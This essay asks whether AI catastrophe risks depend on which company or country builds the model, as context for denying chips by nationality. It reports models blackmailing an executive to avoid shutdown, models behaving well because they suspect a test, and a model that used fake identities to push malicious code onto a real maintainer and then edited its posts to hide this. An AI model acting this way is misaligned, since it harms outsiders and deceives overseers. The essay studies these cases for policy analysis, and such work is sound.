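# Which AI catastrophes depend on who builds the AI, and what that means for denying chips by nationality

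## Four kinds of AI catastrophe and how a developer's identity can affect them

An AI catastrophe is widespread and severe harm that an AI system causes or helps people to cause. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global social and political order as a yardstick. AI has not yet caused harm on that scale, so the debate relies on estimates and arguments. Much of it concerns who builds the most capable systems. We can make this issue more precise by asking which dangers would change, and by how much, if a different company under a different government had trained the same model.

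The models at issue are frontier models, AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Training one takes a great deal of compute, the processing capacity that specialised chips supply for training and running AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung explain in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that deep learning, the dominant method in AI, performs steadily better with more data and computing power. A developer without chips therefore has trouble keeping up. A chip export control is a government rule that requires a licence to sell certain advanced chips, or the equipment to make them, to particular foreign buyers. Some of these rules, including the current US rules on China, apply to buyers based on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

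Governments also have military and commercial reasons for such rules, but the rules help protect against AI catastrophe only if the danger depends on who builds the AI or how far ahead one builder is. Rendall and colleagues argue against a race between the United States and China to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and the answer to the thought experiment differs among the dangers they describe. A country that races may be overtaken, and how bad that is depends on the rival. The race may start a war. Or the winner may lose control of its AI, in which case the system's aims would decide what happens next, whichever country had trained it.

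### Whose intention causes the harm

AI catastrophes can be sorted by whose intention causes the harm: the AI system's, nobody's, a user's, or that of whoever controls the AI.

In misalignment, an AI system pursues aims that its developer did not intend, in the worst case beyond human control. Rendall and colleagues point out that a system can behave strategically whether or not it has any experiences, and that it could harm people without being hostile to them, simply by consuming resources they need. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give a milder example in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. In their example, an AI system confidently gives answers that it knows are wrong, and the answers pass its human overseers' checks.

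An accident is serious harm that nobody intended and no AI system pursued, caused by error, malfunction or poor safety practice. In an example from Shah and colleagues, an AI agent running a power grid causes an outage by overloading a transmission line that it doesn't know needs maintenance. Accidents differ from misalignment in what the system knows. The same outage would count as misalignment if the agent had known that the line needed maintenance and that its operators didn't want such an outage.

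Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The AI may work exactly as its developer designed it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) cites Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that wanted to bring about the end of the world, as an example of the kind of user to fear. In 1995, its members released a toxic chemical on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. An AI system with expert knowledge of biology might supply the skills such a group lacks.

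Power concentration occurs when a person, company, faction or state uses AI to gain or keep power that others can no longer check. Here too the AI may work perfectly, and there may be no deaths. Past dictatorships depended on very large numbers of willing officials. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI could let an ever smaller group watch and control a population without those officials, and could help a regime survive moments of weakness such as the death of its leader.

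The same government can be guilty of both misuse and power concentration, so we distinguish them by purpose. Using AI to attack another country's hospitals and power stations is misuse, because the purpose is damage, whereas a government that uses AI to find and silence its own opponents until nobody can remove it from office is concentrating power.

Preventing one kind of catastrophe can leave the others in place. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that even if researchers fully understood alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people give them) and every frontier developer applied that knowledge, only the misalignment risk would disappear.

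### Where published taxonomies put the developer

Other authors divide AI catastrophes differently. Chin surveyed the published overviews of catastrophic AI risk and found their coverage and categories "fairly subjective". The choices that matter for the thought experiment are how a scheme classifies power concentration and whether it allows the developer's intentions to vary.

In 2019, people usually divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved unexpectedly. They added a third category, structure, which covers the environment in which people build and use AI and the incentives they face. Their historical parallel is the European railway system before the First World War. Although the trains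 worked as their builders intended, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which on one prominent interpretation helped to bring on the war.

Hendrycks and colleagues divide catastrophic AI risks into malicious use, the AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. They put power concentration under malicious use, as "top-down" misuse by governments and corporations in contrast to "bottom-up" misuse by citizens. That is a reasonable way to group wrongdoing, but it combines two cases in which the developer matters for different reasons. A terrorist is an outsider to the company whose model he uses, so a different developer would change his chances mainly through its safeguards and security. A ruler may own the developer or give it orders, so replacing the developer can mean replacing the person whose ambition is the danger.

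*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classifies power concentration as a systemic risk, defined as a threat that emerges from AI's place in larger systems without any single actor intending it. If power becomes concentrated this way, a better-intentioned developer offers less protection than Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme would suggest. Deliberate and unintended concentration both seem possible. Someone could stage a coup with AI help, or the market could leave one company with most of the compute without anyone planning it.

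Shah and colleagues distinguish misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, but none of these covers harm that the developer itself intends. They define misuse as harm that a user causes against the developer's intent, and misalignment as harm that the AI system knowingly causes against the developer's intent. Harm the developer intends is not a mistake either, and it is not structural in their sense, because they reserve that term for harms that a change in one person's behaviour would not have prevented. They say that their areas are not exhaustive, and it is understandable that a company writing its own safety plan assumes its own intentions are good. But that assumption makes the scheme of little use for asking what happens when the developer's intentions change.

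Two government lists of AI risks also lack a heading for power concentration. In Chin's summary, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers four systemic risks: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A Chinese framework divides risks into those inherent in AI systems and those that arise from their applications.

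*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) comes closest to building the thought experiment into its categories. It sorts harms into six types by accountability. The harm is diffusion of responsibility if no unified group is accountable for the technology. If one is, the harm is "bigger than expected" when the creators did not expect a major impact, "worse than expected" when they expected a major impact but not a substantial risk to society, and willful indifference when they expected the risk but did not intend harm. Intended harm is state weaponization if the creators were acting for a state, and criminal weaponization otherwise. The same product can therefore cause a different type of harm when its maker changes. In one of the paper's stories, a company's automated testing system learns to gain users by causing problems that only the company's own tools can solve. Employees complain, but the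 managers keep putting off changing a profitable strategy. This is willful indifference because the managers know about the problem and carry on, whereas the same harm would have been "worse than expected" if they had not known.

A more recent list, in Barak (2026), *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, explicitly names a political system. The essay, by a computer scientist with posts at Harvard and OpenAI, has separate headings for a few people taking control of a democracy from within and for a "geopolitical shift toward authoritarianism", in which authoritarian countries come to dominate democratic ones. The other headings are catastrophic misuse, catastrophic misalignment, and a "hot mess" in which many smaller failures add up. Barak guesses that if the arrival of AGI goes badly, it will go badly in this last way. Replacing one developer would probably do little to prevent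 such a disaster, because it would have many causes.

The table shows where the four kinds of catastrophe would fall in each scheme. Where a paper does not discuss a kind by name, its placement follows from the paper's definitions.

| Scheme | Misalignment | Accident | Misuse | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident | Accident | Misuse | Misuse, or structure in the case of monopolies |
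| Critch and Russell | Worse than expected | Bigger or worse than expected | Criminal or state weaponization | State weaponization, or willful indifference by a company |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rogue AIs | Organizational risks | Malicious use | Malicious use |
| Shah and colleagues | Misalignment | Mistakes | Misuse | None, if the developer intends it |
| Grey and Segerie | Misalignment | An amplifier of every other risk | Misuse | Systemic risks |
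| Barak | Misalignment and loss of control | Part of the "hot mess" | Catastrophic misuse | Two headings, domestic and geopolitical |

### A crash that fits three headings

In early 2018 an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would have made the crash an ordinary technical accident. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, it did not brake because engineers had switched off the emergency brake, fearing that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

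One death is far from a catastrophe, but the case shows that how we classify the cause affects whether the developer's identity matters. If the crash was a technical accident, the victim would have lived if a company with better software had been testing the car. If it was willful indifference, the victim would have lived if another company's engineers had been in charge and had left the brake on. If the cause was structural, a different company probably would not have prevented the death, because any company with strong rivals and a sceptical boss would have faced the same temptation.

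Researchers have also argued about this choice of words for AI catastrophes. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong ("x-risk" is existential risk), one commenter placed negligent but unintended harm somewhere between "accident" and "misuse". Rohin Shah, the first author of the DeepMind plan, replied that calling a product failure an accident does not excuse anyone. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To Shah, "structural" suggests that no particular person or organization was in the wrong. Used that way, the label assumes an answer to whether it mattered who built the AI.

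The facts of the Uber crash rule out a purely technical explanation, which leaves Uber's own character and the pressure it was under. Uber's character made the difference if most rival companies left their emergency brakes on under similar pressure; otherwise, the pressure did.

### The parts of a developer's identity

A developer's identity here means the competence and care of the company that trains the model, the intentions of that company and its government, and the political system they answer to. It helps to separate these because a developer can do well on one and badly on another.

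Competence and care cover how well a company tests its models, how securely it guards them, and whether it will delay a release when something looks wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how an AI company could fail here by accidentally leaking a model, losing one to thieves, spending too little on safety research or suppressing the worries of its own staff. Intentions are what the company and its government want the AI for. The political system consists of the courts, legislatures, elections and press that can stop them. Of two governments with equally bad intentions, the one facing weaker checks may be able to do much more harm.

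A political system can also change after the training run ends. Barak observes that American legislators and judges have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive branch, and that existing limits on government were not designed for what AI makes possible, such as mass automated decisions about citizens. A developer that answers to a working democracy today may no longer answer to one by the time its models are powerful enough to matter.

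How much each part of a developer's identity matters depends on the kind of catastrophe. Misalignment means that an AI causes harm against its developer's intentions, so replacing a developer that has good aims with one that has bad aims does not by itself change the chance of misalignment. A different developer can change that chance only by being more or less competent and careful, or by answering to a political system that forces it to take more care. The risk of power concentration depends mostly on the developer's intentions and political system.

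Skill at alignment can reduce the risk that a developer loses control of its AI while increasing the risk that people misuse it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that aligned AGI creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly add to that risk, although they think a technique that avoids the tradeoff is possible in principle. For example, a government that wants to rule without opposition may lose control of its AI if its engineers are bad at alignment, whereas good engineers would give it an AI that follows its orders. So a claim that some developer is "safer" means little unless it specifies which catastrophe it is about.

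A developer's circumstances, as distinct from its identity, are the conditions that would press on any developer in the same position. One example is a narrow lead, the lead being the time by which the most advanced developer or country is ahead of the next. A developer with a three-year lead can spend a few extra months on testing and stay well ahead, but one with a three-month lead may lose first place by doing the same. Race pressure is the resulting incentive to cut safety work for fear that a rival will get ahead. Rendall and colleagues warn that it could produce a race to the bottom in both safety practice and regulation.

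Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer a test for telling the two apart. In a structural problem, the level of risk stays basically the same even if one agent changes its behaviour. They compare it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving. Applying the test to AI companies means imagining a different developer with the same lead, the same rivals and the same state of alignment research. Any danger that remains comes from those circumstances.

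*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts, who gave estimates over three rounds in late 2025 and could revise them after seeing each other's reasoning. The experts put the chance that competitive dynamics would lead to catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6% if governments and companies carried on as usual. The paper describes a collective-action problem in which a developer that slows down for safety bears the whole burden, while the benefit goes to society at large. That argument applies wherever the developer has its headquarters.

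A developer's care and the pressure it faces are not fully separate, because developers can differ in how much they give way to the same pressure, and that difference is part of their care. Policies also tend to change both at once. Denying chips to a foreign company may change which developer trains the leading model, but it also changes the lead.

### Measuring the identity effect

Expected harm is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by its severity. For a catastrophe of type *k* and a developer *a*, write P_k(a) for the probability over some fixed period and S_k(a) for the severity if the catastrophe happens. Then

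h_k(a) = P_k(a) × S_k(a)

and the identity effect of having developer *a* in place of developer *b* is

h_k(a) − h_k(b)

with everything else held fixed, including the model's capability and the size of the lead. A positive result means that *a* is the more dangerous of the two for that type of catastrophe.

An example with invented figures shows why the difference is a better guide than the ratio. In it, misalignment has a severity of 100 and a probability of 11% if *a* trains the model and 10% if *b* does. Power concentration has a severity of 10 and a probability of 15% if *a* trains the model and 5% if *b* does.

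Misalignment: 0.11 × 100 − 0.10 × 100 = 11 − 10 = 1

Power concentration: 0.15 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1

Both identity effects equal 1, so replacing *a* with *b* removes the same amount of expected harm in each case. But in relative terms, *a* is only 10% worse than *b* on misalignment and 200% worse on power concentration. Someone who looks only at ratios will wrongly conclude that power concentration depends on the developer and misalignment does not.

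The example also shows that most of the risk remains under the better developer. Adding the two types together, which ignores how they affect each other, gives 12.5 under *a* and 10.5 under *b*, so choosing *b* removes 16% of the total. Of the remaining 10.5, 10 is misalignment risk, which is present under both developers.

The misalignment result is less secure than the power concentration result. If the true probability of misalignment under *a* is 10% instead of 11%, its identity effect disappears. An error of the same size in the power concentration figure, 14% instead of 15%, only lowers the effect from 1 to 0.9. Nobody can currently estimate such probabilities to within a percentage point. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, the average estimate for catastrophe from power centralization was 18.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.1% to 24.8%. The difference in risk between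 two developers may be easier to judge than the risk from either one, since people who disagree about how hard alignment is can still agree about which company tests its models more thoroughly. Even so, any claim about a small difference in a very severe risk needs good evidence.

Severity is no easier to estimate than probability. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or an intangible harm on the scale of civilization. Their experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% probability of reaching that threshold by 2030. Earlier forecasting tournaments, one of which used a threshold of 800 million deaths, produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same date. A probability therefore means little unless the severity is also stated. The survey also placed authoritarian lock-in, a regime that nobody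 can remove, in the same severity band as a million deaths, though the researchers concede that more than 100 million might be a closer match. In the illustrative example, raising the severity of power concentration from 10 to 100 would raise its identity effect from 1 to 10.

Severity can also depend on the developer, which is why it carries an *a* in the formula. The identity effect then splits into two parts:

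h_k(a) − h_k(b) = [P_k(a) − P_k(b)] × S_k(b) + P_k(a) × [S_k(a) − S_k(b)]

Part of the identity effect comes from a difference in how likely the catastrophe is, and the rest from a difference in how bad it would be. If power concentration had a probability of 10% under either developer, but a severity of 20 under *a* and 10 under *b*, the identity effect would again be 1, all of it from severity. For the worst form of misalignment, the severity part is presumably zero, because human extinction is equally bad whichever company's system causes it.

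Much of the disagreement about power concentration is over how good or bad the outcome would be. Barak holds that a world dominated by China would not be free unless China's present regime changes. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the Chinese Communist Party, takes a largely utilitarian view and argues that some common reasons for disliking the party are less decisive over the long term than they seem. Two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about how much the developer's identity matters, because one values freedom for its own sake and the other counts only welfare.

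Existing surveys don't help much with filling in the formula for particular developers. Saeri and colleagues had experts rate each risk under two scenarios, business as usual and practical mitigation. The scenarios differ in how much governments and companies do to mitigate the risks, but they don't specify which company trains the model or under which government. The 18% for power centralization is therefore a kind of average over whatever developers the experts had in mind. Estimating how the risk differs between any two developers requires arguments about each type of catastrophe and evidence of how developers and governments behave.

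## Misalignment: whether a different developer would be less likely to lose control

The simplest reason to think that a developer's identity matters little for misalignment is that good intentions don't help once a company has lost control of its AI. On the other hand, some companies are more careful than others, and care should make a loss of control less likely.

### The argument that any builder would fail

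Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, make the strongest case that the developer's identity doesn't affect the risk of losing control. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, whoever built it.

Their argument starts from how AI systems are trained. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a system's outputs score well, and nobody can yet read the system's aims from those numbers. Many different aims would produce the same good scores, so the system may well end up with one its developer did not intend. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who use contraception. They argue that a system far more capable than humans would then have reason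 to gather resources for its own aims and to prevent anyone from switching it off. They think it would succeed, leaving nobody to learn from the failure and try again. They propose an international ban on building superintelligence because they think a more careful company or country would fail too.

American and Chinese developers use similar methods: they all train large neural networks on vast collections of text and then reward the kinds of answers they prefer. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) gives a small indication of how similar the resulting models can be. It reports the results of giving a standard survey of cultural values to six models, some of them from the Chinese company DeepSeek. All six gave answers closer to those of the United States than to China's. But survey answers are a poor guide to what a model does when it is about to fail at a task, and models trained in similar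 ways behave very differently in that situation.

The claim that training can give models unintended aims has more support than it had when the book came out, because models have now taken harmful actions against real people that nobody asked for. It is less clear what those actions reveal about the models' aims. In the best-documented case, from July 2026, the investigators think the model was probably trying to finish its assigned task. That is a failure of alignment, but it falls short of a lasting aim that a system would defend against all of humanity. Whether unintended aims would lead to human defeat depends on how capable the system is and how well people defend themselves, and this has not yet been tested.

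Yudkowsky and Soares's strongest point is that a system no one can control would not serve any country. Although that outcome would be equally severe whoever built the system, some developers could be less likely to cause it. Yudkowsky and Soares treat it as equally likely only because they put the probability close to 100% for every developer.

To see how much depends on this, suppose that alignment could turn out to be easy, hard or somewhere in between. If it is easy, even a careless developer keeps control, and if it is hard, even a careful one loses it. Care makes a difference only in the middle case. Write m for the probability of the middle case, and q for the chance that a particular developer loses control if that case holds. The difference in risk between developers *a* and *b* is then

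P(a) − P(b) = m × [q(a) − q(b)]

Suppose, with invented figures, that m is 40% and that in the middle case a careless developer loses control 50% of the time and a careful one 10%. The difference is 0.40 × (0.50 − 0.10), or 16 percentage points. Someone who largely agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares might put m at 5%, which reduces the difference to 2 points. Someone nearly sure that alignment is easy would get the same small number. Extreme pessimists and extreme optimists can therefore agree that the builder hardly changes the probability of losing control, although even 2 points is a lot of expected harm if the result is human extinction.

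### What a careful developer can do

A developer can devote more money, staff and compute to alignment research than its rivals do, but its advantage shrinks if they copy the results. Companies publish a good deal of alignment research, and a method described in a paper should work as well for DeepSeek in Hangzhou as for a developer in San Francisco. The original developer still has the staff who know how to apply the method, and it may be more willing to use compute on it rather than on making the model more capable.

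A developer can also test its models more thoroughly before release and let outsiders test them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. One was a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, from the American company Anthropic, so Anthropic could still have changed it or held it back. Souly, Kirk and colleagues report no confirmed sabotage in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, although two of the Claude models often refused to engage with the work. Such testing is limited because a model may behave well only because it recognises a test, and a company may use a powerful model internally long before release.

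A bad test result helps only if the developer acts on it. Anthropic pledged not to train a model unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate, but dropped the pledge in 2026. A company's promise to wait is therefore weak evidence of how long it will wait, especially if its lead is short.

If a company will not stop, its government might force it to. The government would have to learn of the danger, understand it and have the power to halt a training run or shut down a data centre, all before the system could no longer be stopped.

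### The same scenarios for different developers' models

If a developer's care makes a difference, testing several developers' models in the same situations should reveal it. The best-known early attempt is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published in June 2025. They tested 16 models as office agents at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model reads emails revealing that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and is having an affair. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta each did so in 80%. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 79%, no more often than these four American models.

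The study had only three scenarios, and critics found them contrived. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 35 more varied ones, covering five kinds of threat to the model in each of seven industries. While doing routine office tasks, the model comes across a threat, such as a plan to replace it, and an opportunity to do something improper about it. Nobody points out either one, and there is no time pressure. The researchers ran each scenario 25 times on each of 10 models (875 runs per model) and had another AI model judge the results. A human expert who checked 105 of the judgements mostly agreed with them.

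Rates of misaligned behaviour ranged from 0.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 62.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek-R1, the only Chinese model, had a rate of 33.1%, slightly below Grok 4.20 at 36.3%. When the researchers removed both the threat and the opportunity, no model exceeded 1.3%, so the models were reacting to the situation, not misbehaving at random. DeepSeek-R1's rate was less than half its blackmail rate in the Anthropic study. Such rates depend heavily on the scenarios, so only comparisons within one test are very informative.

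One Chinese model, first released in January 2025, cannot represent a country. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested a broader sample of 24 models from nine companies, including six Chinese models. They used 904 scenarios, many with several rounds of conversation in which a simulated user raises the pressure. About 30% of the scenarios test for scheming or whether a model accepts human correction, and the rest cover matters such as honesty and resistance to manipulation. A model passed a scenario if it scored at least 4 out of 5. The judge was a Claude model, which might have favoured other Claude models, but Petrova and Burden found negligible bias of that kind and close agreement with human raters.

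The table gives the range across each company's models. A high figure is bad in the first column of results and good in the second.

| Company | Country | Misaligned behaviour, Zhang and colleagues | Scenarios passed, Petrova and Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 0.2–7.0% | 79.9–90.0% |
| OpenAI | United States | 4.2–18.5% | 64.0–87.1% |
| Google | United States | 54.6–62.1% | 61.1–70.9% |
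| xAI | United States | 36.3% | 66.7% |
| Meta | United States | Not tested | 50.6–57.4% |
| Moonshot | China | Not tested | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek | China | 33.1% | 65.9% |
| Alibaba | China | Not tested | 52.7–65.6% |
| Mistral | France | Not tested | 42.8–49.1% |

In the second test, the best models from the five American companies average 74.4% and those from the three Chinese companies average 66.0%, a gap of 8.4 points. The best and worst of the five American companies are 32.6 points apart. Without Anthropic and OpenAI, the American average drops to 65.0% and the American lead disappears. These results therefore show little sign of a general American advantage, though Anthropic and OpenAI are well ahead of everyone else.

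Those two companies may matter more for chip policy than any average, because the most relevant comparison is between the developers that could end up in the lead. On this test, Anthropic and OpenAI have an advantage of more than 20 points over the Chinese developer, xAI has no advantage, and Meta does worse.

Some of that advantage may come from things other than care. All the Chinese models in the sample were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify them. OpenAI's one open-weight model passed 66.9% of the scenarios, almost the same as the best Chinese models, while its closed GPT-5.2 passed 87.1%. Age also matters, so a Chinese company that is a generation behind may look less careful than it is. OpenAI's older GPT-4o passed only 64.0%, less than the best Chinese model. Zhang and colleagues found a similar improvement between generations at Anthropic, where misaligned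 behaviour fell from 7.0% in Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.2% in Sonnet 4.6.

Chinese developers also differ from one another. In *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had models from four Chinese companies write strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game in which each player does best by cheating a cooperative partner but both do badly if both cheat. In simulated populations, the aggressive strategies took over in 9% of runs for DeepSeek's model and 1% for Alibaba's. The Chinese average was 5.0%, the same as the published Western average. This is only indirect evidence about misalignment. The researcher asked each model for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, so the result measures how well the aggressive ones fared and cannot show whether a model would choose aggression by itself.

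The developer's country has a much clearer effect on political speech. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), human reviewers read four Chinese models' answers to 32 politically sensitive questions in Chinese. They classed 94% of the answers from Alibaba's Qwen and 78% of those from DeepSeek as party propaganda, while answers from Zhipu's GLM models were largely factual. Behaviour that developers want is not misalignment, however objectionable. If anything, the finding shows that training can give a model the political habits its developer wants, which is a separate matter from whether the same model would deceive its own operators.

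### What happened with Mythos 5

Anthropic's founders made safety the company's stated purpose, so its failures are a good test of how much a developer's care can achieve. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 hacking exercise in which seven models had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 of 122 runs, a model left the exercise and took action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

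In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who approves changes, into accepting the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A human maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

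AISI's set-up contributed to this. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible to solve within its limits, and AISI had not specifically told the models to leave outsiders alone. But the behaviour also occurred when the model had the instructions it needed.

The incident counts as misalignment rather than an accident only if the model had reason to know that it was attacking outsiders. Mythos 5 had stated in its reasoning that its targets were part of the simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how much that belief mattered. They replayed the run from just before the attack, with a simulated internet. They also edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

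As the researchers made more of these edits, Mythos 5 more often answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 edits, it still attacked in every run they sampled. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Its reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often bad. For instance, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. The clearly invalid reasons all favoured continuing the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", and it makes the incident closer to misalignment than to an honest mistake.

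They then built 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran eight Anthropic and OpenAI models through them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The rate was 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% for Claude Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, and zero for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5. The sample included no Chinese models, so the results cannot be used to compare countries. But Anthropic's models alone ranged from 0% to 60%, so knowing which company built a model guarantees little about how it will behave.

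Capability complicates comparisons between developers. OpenAI's rate rose from zero to 7% and then 32% as its models became more capable. When GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 failed to complete an attack, their reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, while the other models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. A weaker model can therefore look safe because it can't do the harm, so any comparison of a Chinese model with a more advanced American one would need to correct for capability.

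Anthropic's later models did much better, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better training. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models did so far more often, and may have behaved well because they suspected a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret for a related reason: in 89% of runs, it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

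Anthropic's care is easier to see in what it did afterwards. It let AISI's researchers study the model's full reasoning and published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) alongside their findings. It had also searched its own records and found four other incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during hacking tests because of a misconfiguration. Such follow-up makes a company more likely to fix the next model. But it did not prevent Mythos 5's behavior, and with a system capable enough to escape control, the company might not get the chance to fix it.

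### How companies' safety practices compare

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on their safety practices. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Two American companies, xAI and Meta, received grades in the D range, as did the three Chinese companies in the index, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). No company got better than a D for existential safety, which includes having a plan to keep control of AI that is smarter than people.

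The grades resemble the results of Petrova and Burden's test, with a few American companies ahead and the rest level with the Chinese companies. They match the results of Zhang and colleagues less well, because Google's models did worst in that study. The index also relies heavily on what companies publish. In its July 2025 edition, the institute cautioned that voluntary self-governance and information-sharing are less common in Chinese corporate culture, and that Chinese companies already work under binding AI regulations.

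Still, Chinese developers have made different safety commitments from developers elsewhere. Many frontier developers publish a safety policy that lists the dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with such policies in December 2025, and none was Chinese. Chinese developers have mostly made their commitments collectively. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments that covered testing and dedicated safety teams. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a detailed framework that sets thresholds for unacceptable risk and explicitly covers loss of control.

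A framework from a research laboratory does not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba, and it is harder to hold a company to a collective promise than to its own. The American policies are more specific, but the companies that wrote them can change them, as Anthropic did with its pledge. The leading American developers are ahead on paper in guarding against loss of control, and that lead would matter most if they kept to their policies when doing so hurt their business.

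### The Chinese Communist Party's interest in control

A government that could order a halt might make up for a careless company. Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's ruling elite, suggested in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the Chinese Communist Party's preoccupation with control may make it quicker than others to stop a dangerous AI.

Even someone with a low opinion of the party can accept this reasoning, because rulers who tolerate no independent centre of power have strong reason to fear an AI that nobody commands. The party has members and committees inside major companies, so it could hear of trouble early, and it could stop a project without passing a law or winning a court case. It has also accepted large costs to bring companies into line. In November 2020, for example, Chinese regulators halted the finance company Ant Group's share sale, which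 would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. An American company could fight a similar order in court, and politicians in both main parties might be reluctant to support one because they want to stay ahead of China.

But Ant was easy to recognise as a target. Its founder had just criticised the regulators in public, and officials understood what a powerful lender could do. A misaligned AI might behave well until it was too late to stop it, so the authorities would need people who knew what to look for.

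Others see safety research as China's weakness. In the comments on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a 2025 LessWrong post, one person argued that far fewer people in China work on the dangers of superintelligence, and that much of the country's safety research probably deals with matters such as factual errors and politically incorrect answers. The same person asked where China's equivalents of AISI and METR were. Another commenter cited a 2024 Concordia AI report as evidence that Chinese experts do discuss AI safety, sometimes including the risk of extinction, but conceded that the subject is much less prominent there than in the United States.

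The gap between Chinese and Western work on AI safety has probably narrowed. In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart to the Western safety institutes, and Concordia AI reported in 2025 that Chinese research on frontier AI safety had more than doubled in a year. Chinese engineers can also read the Western research. But someone with the authority to stop a project, or someone that person listens to, must still be able to recognise the warning signs and be willing to report them.

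Controlling what an AI says is also different from controlling the AI. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required public chatbots to pass a security assessment, and much of the testing is for forbidden content. The political answers from Qwen and DeepSeek suggest that the rules do affect what models say. But a model could pass every such test and still deceive its operators when a task went badly. The party's interest in control would reduce the risk of misalignment only if officials also looked for that kind of deception. The party also wants powerful AI for economic and military reasons, which gives it a motive to let development continue that it did not have with Ant.

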